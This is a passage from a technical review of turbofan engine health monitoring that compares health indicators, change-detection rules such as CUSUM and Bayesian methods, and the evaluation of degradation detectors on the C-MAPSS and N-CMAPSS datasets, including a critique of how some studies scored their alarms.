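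A distance has no direction, so it can't identify the fault. Cottrell and colleagues kept some of the directional information by placing each flight's residuals on a map of 400 cells, where similar flights lie close together, and tracing each engine's path across it. They left linking particular paths to particular faults for later work.

### Measuring reconstruction error

The learned approach uses an autoencoder trained on healthy flights. The health indicator is its reconstruction error, |x − x̂|, where x is the actual reading and x̂ is the network's reproduction of it. Unlike a covariance matrix, an autoencoder can represent curved relationships between sensors.

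It also needs more data from healthy engines, covering the full range of flight conditions. Dersin, Goglio and colleagues, in *Analytical Health Indices*, note that such data are often hard to get in industry. A regression on operating conditions alone may be better when data are limited, according to *Health Index Estimation Through Integration of General Knowledge with Unsupervised Learning* (2024), though it may do worse when the readings contain outliers.

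The sensor with the largest autoencoder error may be healthy. Each of an autoencoder's outputs depends on all of its inputs, so one faulty reading can distort the outputs for healthy sensors. Dahiya and Gupta (2026) describe the same problem in models that predict sensors from one another, in *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*.

### Where the three approaches break

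| | Engine model | Distance from healthy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | A model matched to the engine type, and enough sensors | Normalised readings from healthy flights | Many healthy flights across all conditions |
| A sensor drifts | A healthy module appears worn | The distance grows | The error grows, perhaps at the wrong sensor |
| The engine flies in a new condition | Copes if the physics still holds there | The expected reading may be wrong | A healthy engine may look abnormal |
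| Two faults move the sensors alike | Several diagnoses fit | Same distance for both | Same error for both |
| Result | Efficiency and flow of each module | One number | One number, or one per sensor |

Bolemant and Noethen explain in *Turbofan Sensor-FDI-Bench* that the engine, the environment or the sensor can each cause a deviation, and that it is difficult to tell which did from the readings alone. Dahiya and Gupta tested a learned method on a diesel engine. They injected five kinds of sensor fault, and 92.1% of the diagnoses their system issued were correct. When they injected faults that were not in its training data, such as stuck readings, it still gave one of the five diagnoses it was trained on in 90 to 98% of cases. They also caution that a physical change in the engine can set off the alarm, so an alarm doesn't confirm that a sensor has failed.

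### A readable example: the fuzzy tree

Only the engine-model approach identifies a module for maintenance staff to inspect. Henry and colleagues aim for the same kind of result with a fuzzy tree, which uses learned rules to estimate each component's health and then derives remaining life from those estimates. A fuzzy rule uses graded categories, so a temperature can be partly "medium" and partly "high". For example, one rule gives the high-pressure compressor an efficiency change of −0.00186 if its outlet temperature is high, the bypass pressure is low and the combustor outlet pressure is medium.

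The inputs are the averages of 13 sensors over the cruise part of each flight, after condition normalisation and smoothing. One set of rules covering every combination of three categories for 13 sensors would need 1,594,323 rules, but the tree has 411 because each part handles only a few inputs:

1. Ten small rule sets, one for each health parameter, use three sensors each.
2. A fixed scale turns each component's estimates into a damage score from 0 to 1, based on the range of values among degrading engines in the training data.
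3. The scores combine into one for each shaft, and the two shaft scores give the remaining life.

The team fitted the first stage to the simulator's true health values and then froze it, so that training the model to predict remaining life could not change what the component estimates meant. Only 63 of the 333 parameters were fitted to remaining life.

Henry and colleagues tested the tree on N-CMAPSS. Its root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, was 8.44 flights on ten test engines with several degrading modules and 11.51 flights on all 39 test engines. The nearest comparable model, a neural network with 10,631 parameters, has a reported RMSE of 8.20 flights, but it used different inputs and treated early life differently. Henry and colleagues also cap the remaining life, which lowers their error.

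To find out which components the sensors can reveal, the team tried all 286 possible sets of three sensors for each health parameter. To pass, an estimate had to follow the true value and stay low when the fault was on the other shaft. Both high-pressure compressor parameters and the low-pressure turbine's efficiency passed clearly, while the high-pressure turbine's parameters passed narrowly. The low-pressure turbine's flow had the strongest correlation with the true value, 0.90, but it also passed only narrowly because its estimate responded to faults on the other shaft. No set of three sensors worked for the fan or the low-pressure compressor.

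That gap also affects estimates of remaining life. When the team withheld the fan-only engines from training and tested on them, the RMSE was 19.59 flights, compared with 10 to 13 for the other groups. The damage score rose only part of the way, and the estimates stayed too high, which is more dangerous than estimating too low. This may be because the engine's controller holds fan speed steady, so fan damage shows up in fuel flow and temperatures, which other faults also change.

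In Leyli-Abadi and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, the low-pressure turbine was among the hardest modules to estimate. Their simulator, sensors and tests were different, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis for each engine type.

When the team let training to predict remaining life change the damage scores, the RMSE on multi-fault engines fell from 8.07 to 6.78 flights in cross-validation, but the scores no longer described the components. The team also trained the tree on true health values, which no airline has, and never tested whether it can distinguish damage in the high-pressure compressor from damage in the high-pressure turbine on the same shaft.

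### Judging a health indicator

Without true health values, researchers usually judge an indicator by the shape of its curve. Monotonicity measures how consistently the curve moves in one direction. *An Unsupervised Framework for Dynamic Health Indicator Construction* (2025), a study of bearings, smooths the indicator, then divides the difference between the number of rises and the number of falls by the number of steps. An indicator that rises 80 times and falls 20 times over 100 steps scores 0.6.

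*From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025) describes a health indicator's trendability as its correlation with the number of operating cycles, and its prognosability as how similar its values are across similar units, particularly at failure. A common formula for prognosability is exp(−s/m), where s is the standard deviation of the final values and m is the average change from start to finish. If s is 5% of m, the score is about 0.95.

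Useless indicators can score well on these measures. A simple count of flights has perfect monotonicity and trendability without using any sensor data. An indicator that stays at 1 until the last flight and then drops to 0 has perfect prognosability but gives no warning. A good indicator on a real engine may lose monotonicity, because it should show the engine's health improving after a compressor wash.

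Thil, Read and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator*, compared these scores with actual predictions. They built some indicators from an autoencoder by measuring the distance between its internal signals for a reading and for its reconstruction, with or without adjusting for correlations. Another indicator was the model's uncertainty, which they estimated by running it repeatedly with some units switched off at random. They then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict remaining life from each indicator.

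| Indicator | FD001 prognosability | FD001 RMSE | FD003 prognosability | FD003 RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 0.748 | 19.74 | 0.617 | 31.21 |
| Plain distance, encoder layers | 0.850 | 21.64 | 0.774 | 27.63 |
| Adjusted distance, encoder layers | 0.617 | 20.67 | 0.148 | 16.40 |
| Plain distance, middle layer | 0.883 | 18.42 | 0.325 | 21.66 |
| Adjusted distance, middle layer | 0.545 | 18.32 | 0.630 | 24.05 |

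On FD003 the indicator with the lowest prognosability gave the best predictions. On FD001 the indicators with the highest and lowest prognosability predicted almost equally well. Thil and colleagues add that prognosability often reaches 0.99 for indicators that predict poorly, though none of the five compared here scores that high. The FD003 result may be due to its engines having two fault types, since an indicator that ends at different values for compressor and fan faults would have low prognosability but still carry useful information.

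One proposed test judges indicators by how well they predict remaining life. Combinations of indicators did best, with an RMSE of 11.23 flights on FD001, slightly worse than the 11.17 of the best published result cited for comparison. But the test needs scarce run-to-failure records, and it would favour the version of Henry and colleagues' tree whose damage scores no longer describe the components.

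## Deciding when an engine has begun to degrade

An engine's health indicator moves a little on every flight because of noise, weather and ordinary wear. An airline needs a rule for raising an alarm before it can act on the indicator. A rule that reacts sooner to a real fault also produces more alarms on healthy engines.

### Delay against false alarms

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out the basic version. Readings X₁, X₂, … arrive one at a time. Before an unknown time they are independent draws from a distribution f₀, and from that time on they are draws from another distribution, f₁. The alarm time τ may depend only on the readings that have already arrived. Two averages describe how good a rule is:

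ARL(τ) = E∞[τ]

CADD(τ) = maxₙ Eₙ[τ − n | τ ≥ n]

The average run length (ARL) is the average number of readings before a false alarm if no change ever happens. The conditional average detection delay (CADD) is the average delay in detecting a change that comes at reading n, given that no alarm has gone off before then, taken at the n that makes this delay longest. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), an overview of monitoring many data streams at once, still starts from these two measures.

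Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms with simulated readings whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500, which is too small to see on a plot. With an alarm limit of 2, their detector flags the change 60 readings later. A limit of 1 would allow faster detection, but it causes a false alarm at reading 112.

No rule can escape this trade. If false alarms are to come only once every A readings on average, then for large A the delay is at least about ln A / D, where D measures how different f₁ is from f₀. For bell-shaped readings that jump by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2, so the smallest achievable delay is roughly

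2 ln A / δ²

Halving the size of the jump therefore quadruples the delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 5 readings to the delay if the jump is one standard deviation, but about 74 if it is a quarter of one. An airline can make false alarms rare without much extra delay only for faults that show clearly in the readings.

The theory also assumes that both distributions are known, that readings are independent, and that the change is sudden. Engine data usually violate all three.

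### A threshold, with or without persistence

The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single reading passes a limit. *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, from the software company JMP, calculates how this rule performs with limits three standard deviations above and below the healthy average. On average, a false alarm comes every 370 readings, and a jump of one standard deviation takes 44 readings to detect.

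Adding persistence means waiting for several readings in a row beyond the limit. If a healthy reading passes the limit with probability p, and readings are independent, the average wait for r such readings in a row is

(1 − pʳ) / ((1 − p)·pʳ)

If each reading from a healthy engine has a 1% chance of passing the limit (p = 0.01), acting on a single such reading gives a false alarm every 100 flights on average. Requiring two in a row raises the average to 10,100 flights, and requiring three raises it to about a million. Requiring more readings also delays the detection of small faults. After a jump of one standard deviation, each reading has only a 9% chance of passing the same limit, so two in a row take 128 flights on average.

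The million-flight figure also holds only if the readings are independent, but a week of unusual weather or a dirty compressor can push several consecutive readings over the limit on a healthy engine.

Sánchez and colleagues use a rule of this kind on C-MAPSS. It issues an alert only when their autoencoder's reconstruction error stays above a threshold computed from the data, and they report high recall (the share of degraded flights caught) with few false alarms. They trained the autoencoder only on the part of each record they counted as healthy, so it would treat any damage already present there as normal.

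### Adding up small deviations: CUSUM

A threshold rule forgets every reading that did not pass the limit. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of small excesses instead. For a residual x, measured in healthy standard deviations, the upward version is

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k), with an alarm when Cₙ > h

The allowance k is subtracted on every flight, so a healthy engine's total keeps falling back to zero. Only a run of readings that average above k can push it up to the limit h. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of course slides (Bourazas, 2026), gives the best allowance as half the jump one wants to catch. For a jump of δ, the logarithm of f₁(x)/f₀(x) is δ(x − δ/2), so a CUSUM with k = δ/2 adds up the evidence for a change. If the theory's assumptions hold, no rule with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter worst-case delay for a jump of exactly that size.

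Suppose the allowance is 0.5, the limit is 5, and a fault raises the residual by 0.05 standard deviations on each flight, with no noise. The residual is 0.05 at flight 1 and 0.10 at flight 2. It first exceeds the allowance at flight 11, so the total stays at zero until then.

| Flight | Residual | Residual minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
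| 15 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| 23 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 4.55 |
| 24 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 5.25 |

The alarm comes at flight 24, when the residual is still well inside the usual three-standard-deviation limits. A CUSUM also gives an estimate of when the change happened, which is the flight after the total was last at zero. Here that is flight 11, ten flights after the drift began.

JMP tabulates how this CUSUM, watching for both rises and falls, compares with the single-reading threshold on noisy data.

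| Size of jump (standard deviations) | Readings to alarm, threshold of 3 | Readings to alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (healthy) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects small jumps much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly, and Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both charts together.

At one reading per flight, a false alarm every 465 readings amounts to about 13 over an engine's 6,000 healthy flights. If only rises matter, the interval doubles to about 930 flights, and the engine would still have six or seven false alarms. Fourteen sensors, each with a two-sided CUSUM, would together produce a false alarm roughly every 33 flights if their noise were independent.

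Raising the limit reduces false alarms but slows detection somewhat. By an approximation that Bourazas gives, an upward CUSUM with a limit of about 9.1 has one false alarm every 60,000 flights and takes about 19 flights to detect a one-standard-deviation jump, instead of about 10. By the same formula, a CUSUM with one false alarm per 10,100 flights detects that jump in about 15 flights. A persistence rule that requires two readings in a row above its limit takes 128 flights at the same false-alarm rate.

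All these figures assume independent readings. If each reading carries over half of the previous reading's deviation, a CUSUM designed to raise a false alarm every 200 readings raises one every 38 readings, according to Bourazas. The standard remedy is to fit a time-series model to healthy data and run the CUSUM on the model's prediction errors.

A CUSUM left running long enough will alarm even on a healthy engine. In *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026), a study of damaged propeller blades on real drone flights, a CUSUM detected all 12 faulty flights, after about 21 seconds on average, but eventually alarmed on all six healthy flights too. A majority vote over smoothed scores within each flight also detected all 12 and wrongly flagged only one healthy flight.

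### Why slow drift is harder than a jump

After a jump, every flight adds the same amount of evidence. A slow drift adds almost none at first, and during that time the CUSUM's total stays near zero. Without noise, a drift of s standard deviations per flight needs about k/s flights to reach the allowance and then another √(2h/s) to build up the total, so the alarm comes at about

k/s + √(2h/s)

For s = 0.05 that is 10 + 14, as in the example. For s = 0.001 it is 500 + 100.

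Noise shortens the wait for an alarm, because random high readings add to the CUSUM's running total. *Package ‘spc’* (Knoth, 2024), the manual for a statistics package, reproduces published averages for a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5.62, which gives a false alarm about once every 1,730 readings.

| Drift per flight (standard deviations) | Alarm without noise (flight) | Average alarm with noise (flight) | Shift reached by then |
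|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25 | 21.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 84 | 61.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.001 | 606 | 275 | 0.3 |

The slowest drift is detected at a smaller shift than the fastest, but after nearly 13 times as many flights. That delay of 275 flights may be acceptable if the fault takes thousands of flights to reach the limit.

A harder problem is that ordinary wear also makes the residual drift slowly. In the earlier exhaust temperature example, the residual rose by 13 °C over 2,000 flights while healthy scatter was 4 °C, which is about 0.0016 standard deviations per flight. Even if that rise were only normal wear, this CUSUM would raise an alarm after between 99 and 275 flights on average. On a real engine, the change that matters is in the residual's slope rather than its level. Engineers can subtract the expected wear, but only if they know the normal rate for that engine. They can also compare each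 flight with a recent baseline, but a moving baseline follows a slow fault as readily as wear.

Drifting sensors raise the same difficulty. Dahiya and Gupta also tested their sensor-fault detector on simulated turbofan readings, where it flagged 36.9% of the 10,707 readings taken while a fault was active. It detected small changes less often than large ones, and the labels count a drift as active from its start, when the error is still tiny. The low detection rate per reading is therefore partly to be expected, and it is weak evidence of how many faults the detector would eventually find.

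### Bayesian online change-point detection

A CUSUM yields an alarm but no probability that a change has happened. Bayesian online change-point detection keeps a probability for every possible answer to the question of how many flights have passed since the last change, a number known as the run length. On each new flight, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each run length r, it computes how likely the new reading is, given the last r flights.
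2. It multiplies the weight of r by that likelihood and by 1 − H, where H is the assumed chance of a change on any one flight. The result becomes the weight of r + 1.
3. It gives a weight to a fresh start, equal to H times the likelihood of the reading under a broad prior for new behaviour.
4. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

An airline could raise the alarm when the total weight on short run lengths passes, say, 95%.

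For example, suppose healthy residuals have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, H is 1 in 1,000, and the average after a change could be anything within several standard deviations of zero. A reading of 4 then raises the probability of a change from 0.1% to about 30%. A second reading of 4 raises it to 99.9%, because one strange reading might be an outlier but two similar ones almost certainly aren't.

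The method works less well when the change is gradual. If the average creeps upwards, each reading is close to the ones just before it, so no single flight stands out. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection Algorithm for Degradation Monitoring and Prognostics*, a 2026 paper on electrical devices, reports synthetic tests in which the algorithm caught abrupt changes without delay but flagged gradual degradation only after the accumulated drift exceeded the noise. In real endurance tests, noise also produced spurious change points, although the estimate of remaining life stayed stable.

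Some changes in an engine are abrupt and worth finding, such as the sudden shift in readings after a compressor wash. A Bayesian detector can find washes in airline data that lack maintenance logs, and the estimate of remaining life can then restart from the engine's cleaner state. But the detector has to distinguish a wash from a fault, which it can do only if someone has specified the direction in which each shifts the readings.

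### Classifiers and learned boundaries

To build a classifier for detection, developers label windows of recent flights as healthy or degraded and train a network to output the probability q that a new window is degraded. The simplest rule raises an alarm when q > 0.5, usually only if q stays above that threshold for some time. It is better to feed ln(q/(1 − q)) into a CUSUM. Apart from a constant that depends on the mix of training examples, this quantity estimates the log-ratio that an ideal CUSUM adds up, so developers do not need to specify f₀ and f₁.

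The weak point is the labels, because training the classifier requires knowing when degradation began. N-CMAPSS includes this information, but C-MAPSS does not. *Hierarchical RUL Prediction for Turbofan Engines Based on Health Stage Classification* (Ensarioglu, 2025) first uses a change-point detector to give each engine its own starting value for remaining life. A classifier then sorts the data into healthy and degraded stages, and a separate model predicts remaining life in each stage. If the detector places the onset 30 flights late, a classifier trained on its output will learn the same delay.

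A one-class support vector machine trains only on healthy data. It learns a boundary around that data and classifies anything outside it as abnormal. The parameter ν caps the share of training points that may fall outside the boundary, and γ sets how tightly the boundary follows the data. The approach is circular, because selecting healthy data requires already knowing when each engine's healthy period ends.

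Jin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A One-Class Support Vector Machine Calibration Method*, handle this circularity by searching for the change points. They guess a change point for each training engine, train the machine on the flights before it, then use the trained machine to label all the flights. A guess scores badly if the labels disagree with it. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best guesses, ran for 10 generations with 105 candidates in each. To narrow the search, the team fixed ν at 0.05 and assumed that the first half of every engine's life was healthy.

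Jin and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 20 of the 249 engines in FD004, the hardest C-MAPSS subset. For most engines, its change points fell where a recurrent network trained on all 249 was most uncertain about remaining life. They used that network's output as ground truth because the data contain none. When they trained the network on only 20 engines, its uncertainty no longer showed clear change points, so the support vector machine needed much less data to produce a similar answer.

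Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with a known onset. Both models could be detecting the flight at which damage rises above the noise, and if damage accelerates smoothly, that flight comes later than the one at which damage begins. The search also requires data from each engine's complete life, because it expresses each change point as a fraction of the engine's lifespan.

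### A change point for each engine: Arunan and colleagues

The best-known attempt to use detected change points in estimating engine life is *A change point detection integrated remaining useful life estimation model* (Arunan, Qin and colleagues, January 2024). Most earlier models capped remaining useful life at the same value for every engine, typically 130 flights. Arunan and colleagues wanted to set each engine's cap from its own data instead.

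**Canonical variates.** The method looks at how readings carry over from flight to flight. After dropping sensors without a useful trend, it keeps 14 channels for FD001 and FD003 and 16 for FD002 and FD004. For each flight it forms a "past" list from the two previous flights and a "future" list from the current flight and the next one. Canonical variate analysis then finds weighted sums of the past list that correlate most strongly with weighted sums of the future list. The calculation is a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into independent directions ranked by strength:

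Σff^(−1/2) · Σfp · Σpp^(−1/2) = U D Vᵀ

Here Σpp and Σff are the covariance matrices of the past and future lists, and Σfp is the covariance between them. The entries of D are the correlations, and the columns of V give the matching weights. The r strongest directions form the canonical variates z, and everything left over forms a residual e:

z = Vᵣᵀ Σpp^(−1/2) x,  e = (I − Vᵣ Vᵣᵀ) Σpp^(−1/2) x

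where x is the past list, scaled to an average of zero. The team used r = 15 for the first three subsets and r = 21 for FD004.

T² is the sum of the squares of z, and Q is the sum of the squares of e. T² rises when the part of the readings that normally persists between flights moves far from its healthy range, and Q rises when the rest does. Their sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the two-flight history from healthy behaviour, so the method measures that distance in two parts and sets a separate alarm limit for each.

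Each limit is the value below which 99% of healthy readings fall. The team estimated the limits from the shape of the healthy data, without assuming a bell curve. About one healthy flight in 100 exceeds each limit, so a single exceedance cannot count as the onset of degradation.

Arunan and colleagues assumed that the first 60 flights of each engine were healthy and used them to calculate limits for T² and Q. In the next 20 flights, both statistics stayed mostly below the limits on every engine they studied, so they concluded that the first 80 flights were healthy. This check can rule out a rapid fault in flights 61 to 80, but not damage that grows slowly from the first flight, because such damage would look almost the same in both periods.

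Engine 116 in FD004 failed after 344 flights. After flight 80, its statistics moved back and forth across their limits for a while, which the team calls a transition period. They define the change point as the first flight after which a statistic stays above its limit until the end of the record. One statistic gives flight 240 and the other gives 249. The team uses the earlier one because an early warning is safer. The engine's RUL ceiling is therefore 344 − 240 = 104. In the training data, its remaining life is 104 at every flight up to 240, then falls by one per flight to zero.

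The files don't record how much damage engine 116 had suffered by flight 240. On the illustrative C-MAPSS curve used earlier, a 344-flight engine has 2% of its final damage at flight 80 and 25% at flight 240. If engine 116 followed a similar curve, its damage began long before it became unmistakable at flight 240.

With these labels, the team trained a three-layer LSTM on windows of 50 flights and tested it on the standard C-MAPSS test engines. They compared its RMSE, in flights, with published results for other LSTM models that used a fixed cap.

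| Subset | Arunan and colleagues | Plain LSTM | Best rival LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 13.59 | 16.14 | 12.27 |
| FD002 | 16.67 | 24.49 | 17.65 |
| FD003 | 12.94 | 16.18 | 12.15 |
| FD004 | 18.69 | 28.17 | 20.21 |

The method beat all the others on FD002 and FD004, the two subsets with six flight conditions, by 5.6% and 7.5% respectively, but did worse than the best of them on FD001 and FD003. Under a scoring formula that penalises overestimates of remaining life more than underestimates, it did best on all four subsets and roughly halved the best previous score on FD002 and FD004.

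### What those results can support

The RMSE in the table measures the error in a network's estimates of remaining life, not the accuracy of the detected change points. The network's training labels came partly from detected change points, but nobody compared a detected onset with a true one. The test records stop before failure, so Arunan and colleagues could not find change points for the test engines and capped all of them at 130.

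Many of the training labels did not come from detection either. Engines that lasted fewer than 200 flights, up to about half of the training engines, had too little data for detection and got the usual change point of 130 flights before failure. An engine that lasted 150 flights is therefore labeled as starting to degrade at flight 20, although the method treats the first 80 flights of a longer-lived engine as healthy. The shortest-lived engine in FD001 lasted 128 flights, so its change point falls before its first flight.

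The results depend heavily on the 200-flight cut-off. When the team lowered it to 175, the RMSE on FD001 rose from 13.59 to 15.89. When they raised it to 225, the RMSE rose to 40.69, which they attributed to having fewer engines to learn from. The RMSE at 200 is identical to the final test result, so they appear to have chosen the cut-off by looking at the test engines. They seem to have chosen r the same way. If so, the reported errors are somewhat lower than the method would achieve on new engines.

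The comparison with rival models also has a gap. Arunan and colleagues liken it to an ablation study, in which researchers remove one component to measure its effect. But the rival models were different networks, tuned by other people, with different input windows and scaling. The team did not test its own LSTM with the same inputs and a fixed cap of 130 for every engine, so part of the gain could come from the three-layer network, or from scaling each sensor by its behaviour before the change point.

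A lower ceiling could also explain some of the improvement in the asymmetric score. A network trained on ceilings like 104 will tend to estimate too low for a test engine with 130 or more flights left, and the team did find conservatively low estimates for engines early in life on FD002 and FD004. The scoring formula penalizes low estimates less than high ones, so a model that estimates low can score well without locating the onset any better.

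### The rule for an engine still in service

The offline rule uses data from later flights. Flight 240 counts as engine 116's change point only because T² or Q never went back below its limit in the remaining 104 flights, which nobody could have known at flight 240.

For engines in service, Arunan and colleagues propose a separate persistence rule, which raises an alarm only when T² or Q stays above its limit for at least λ consecutive flights. They set λ to the length of the longest run of consecutive breaches during healthy operation or the transition period. If λ were 12, for example, and engine 116 went above its limit at flight 240 and stayed there, the alarm would come at about flight 252, with about 92 flights left.

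This is a sensible way to set persistence, because it uses observed false starts instead of assuming independent readings. But the delay then depends on the worst engine in the training data, since one long false start lengthens the wait for every other engine. The method also needs complete records to find the transition period.

The paper reports no detection delays or false-alarm counts for the online rule. The team says the rule could not be used on the test records because they are truncated. But it could have held back some of the training engines and replayed their complete records one flight at a time, which would at least have shown how far the online alarm lags behind the offline mark.

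Arunan and colleagues also warn that the limits can go out of date when equipment is replaced or procedures change, and recommend regular checks of incoming data and retraining. For an airline this would be routine work, because a shop visit changes that engine's healthy baseline.

### What has followed

Later work, such as Ensarioglu's staged model from 2025, has mostly kept the idea of an onset for each engine and changed how to find it. *A novel aeroengine remaining useful life prediction method* (2025) uses a pair of recurrent networks, and detects the start of degradation for each C-MAPSS engine before estimating its remaining life from that point. *Aero engine remaining useful life prediction* places the start where the health indicator is most volatile. That point is certain only when the record is complete, so the method suits labelling training data better than live monitoring.

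Tests on C-MAPSS can show that an onset helps to estimate remaining life, but not that it is in the right place.

N-CMAPSS could settle that, but not every study that uses it attempts to detect onset. *Disentangling Slow and Fast Temporal Dynamics in Degradation Inference* (2025) uses four short-haul engines from subset DS01, training on three and testing on the fourth, which wears fastest. To simplify the evaluation, it discards the healthy period and the transition and keeps only the flights after the fault's onset. An airline would have to detect the onset before it could use such a model.

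## Testing detectors when the true onset is unknown

Researchers score an alarm by comparing it with the flight at which degradation began. C-MAPSS, the dataset most studies use, does not record that flight. Researchers therefore substitute a proxy label, an onset chosen by a simple rule, and the score depends heavily on that rule.

### Different labels for one engine

Some rules treat a fixed share of each record as degraded. Sánchez and colleagues use the last 10% of an engine's life. Somma, Gallien and Stojanović (2025), in *Anomaly Detection in Complex Dynamical Systems*, use the last 40%, as two earlier studies did.

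Other rules count back a fixed number of flights from failure. Capping remaining life at 125 or 130 flights amounts to assuming that every engine starts to degrade that many flights before it fails. *Pneuma* (2026), a benchmark built from real commercial aircraft data, uses the 100 flights before each documented fault as its warning period.

Clustering sorts flights into groups with similar readings, and the researcher takes the first flight in a worn group as the onset. The method needs no assumed life fraction, but the researcher must choose the number of groups.

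In this example, an engine fails after 200 flights and a detector raises its alarm at flight 150. The clustering rows in the table below show the results of k-means, a standard method, on the C-MAPSS example damage curve from earlier, without noise.

| Rule | First degraded flight | Verdict on an alarm at flight 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Last 10% of life | 181 | False, 31 flights early |
| Clustering, two groups | about 156 | False, about 6 flights early |
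| Clustering, three groups | about 131 | Correct, about 19 flights late |
| Last 40% of life | 121 | Correct, 29 flights late |
| Last 100 flights | 101 | Correct, 49 flights late |
| Last 125 flights | 76 | Correct, 74 flights late |
| Last 130 flights | 71 | Correct, 79 flights late |

The rules differ by up to 110 flights, more than half of the engine's life. Somma and colleagues also mention studies that classify whole engines, treating short-lived ones as abnormal. Under that rule, whether this alarm counted as correct would depend on how long the other engines lasted.

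*Pneuma* handles the uncertainty by leaving out doubtful flights. A flight counts as normal only if it is more than 500 flights before a fault and more than 50 after one. This keeps early damage out of the normal data, but flights between 500 and 101 before a fault are labelled neither normal nor abnormal, and a monitor in service has to judge those flights too. The rule also needs long records, since a 200-flight C-MAPSS engine would have no normal flights.

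How researchers count alarms can matter as much as the label. Somma and colleagues report 99.99% precision (the share of flagged flights that are really degraded) and 98.3% recall on FD001. Their autoencoder has eight units in its middle layer, and each unit has a threshold that a quarter of the validation flights exceed. They count a false alarm only if all eight units exceed their thresholds on a flight labelled normal, but they count a detection if just one does on a flight labelled abnormal.

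No working alarm could use that scheme, because it requires knowing in advance whether a flight is normal or abnormal. Eight independent random numbers, each with a 25% chance of exceeding its threshold, would score well under it without using any sensor data. At least one would exceed its threshold on 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, of the abnormal flights, and all eight would do so on only 0.0015% of the normal ones, giving a precision above 99.99%.

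### An autoencoder scored on the last 10% of life

Sánchez and colleagues (January 2026) use one alarm rule for every flight. Their detector is an LSTM autoencoder that takes ten consecutive flights at a time and compresses the 21 sensor channels over those flights into four numbers. The anomaly score is the average squared reconstruction error.

The team trained the detector on the first 85% of every engine's life and set the alarm threshold at the average error on the training windows plus 2.5 standard deviations. For scoring, they labelled the first 90% of each life normal and the last 10% degraded, which leaves a 5% buffer between the training data and the degraded flights.

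| Subset | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Windows labelled degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 0.196 | 0.981 | 0.966 | 0.8% |
| FD002 | 0.374 | 0.799 | 0.982 | 1.3% |
| FD003 | 0.241 | 1.000 | 0.963 | 1.2% |
| FD004 | 0.336 | 0.725 | 0.985 | 1.1% |

On FD001 the detector flagged 98% of the degraded windows and 3.4% of the healthy ones, which gives a specificity (the share of healthy windows that raise no alarm) of 96.6%. It missed more degraded windows on FD002 and FD004, where the team thinks traces of the six flight conditions remain in the readings after normalisation.

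The team illustrates the method with engine 81 of FD001. Its reconstruction error starts rising around flight 185 and crosses the threshold at flight 195, which they mark as the 90% point of its life. The two agree partly because the threshold comes from errors over the first 85% of life, so an engine whose damage grows smoothly will usually cross it only after that point, whenever the damage began. A detector trained on the first 60% would probably raise its alarms earlier, and many of them would count as false under the 10% label.

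The specificity figure is also hard to interpret. A 200-flight engine has 171 windows that end in the first 180 flights, and at FD001's rate about six count as false alarms. If those six come just before flight 181, the detector has probably found real damage six flights before the labelled onset. If they are scattered through the engine's early life, they are six separate nuisance alarms. Readers cannot tell from the published figures which is the case.

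### Base rates and precision

The low precision on FD001 follows from how rare degraded windows are in the scored data. If π is the share of windows that are degraded, then

precision = π·recall / [π·recall + (1 − π)(1 − specificity)]

With π = 0.008, the numerator is 0.0078 and false alarms add 0.0337 to the denominator, so precision is about 19%, close to the reported 0.196. But labelling the last 10% of each life as degraded should make π about 0.1. With the same recall and specificity, precision would then be 0.0981 / (0.0981 + 0.0306), or 76%. For FD002, FD003 and FD004, it would be 83%, 75% and 84%.

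Sánchez and colleagues do not explain why so few of their windows are degraded. The ten-flight windows can't account for it, because a 200-flight engine yields 191 windows, and 11 of them, or 6%, lie entirely within the last 20 flights. The team may have scored NASA's test records, which stop before failure, so that few of them reach the last 10% of life. However, they describe setting aside the last 15% of each record for evaluation, which would make the degraded share larger than 10%.

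Neither 19% nor 76% would apply at an airline, where the share of degraded flights is different again. Recall and specificity don't depend directly on that share, so they are more useful to report, provided the labels are right.

### Are false alarms cheap?

Sánchez and colleagues defend the low precision on safety grounds, arguing that a missed fault could be catastrophic, whereas a false alarm brings a "manageable operational cost". They intend the alerts to prompt an expert review or a more detailed diagnosis, not an automatic shutdown.

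The argument depends on the number of alerts. Suppose an airline has 200 twin-engine aircraft that each fly five times a day, for a total of 2,000 engine-flights. If the detector kept its FD001 specificity, it would flag about 68 healthy engine-flights a day. At FD004's false-positive rate, the lowest of the four, it would flag 30. At half an hour per review, 68 alerts would take 34 hours of expert time a day, or more than four people working full-time.

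Suppose also that each engine flies 6,000 healthy flights and then 400 flights with abnormal degradation, as in the made-up example at the start. The fleet would have a new fault about every three days, and about 200 false alerts per fault. Precision counted by window would still look respectable, at 66%, because the detector flags each fault on 392 of its 400 flights and each flagged flight counts as a success.

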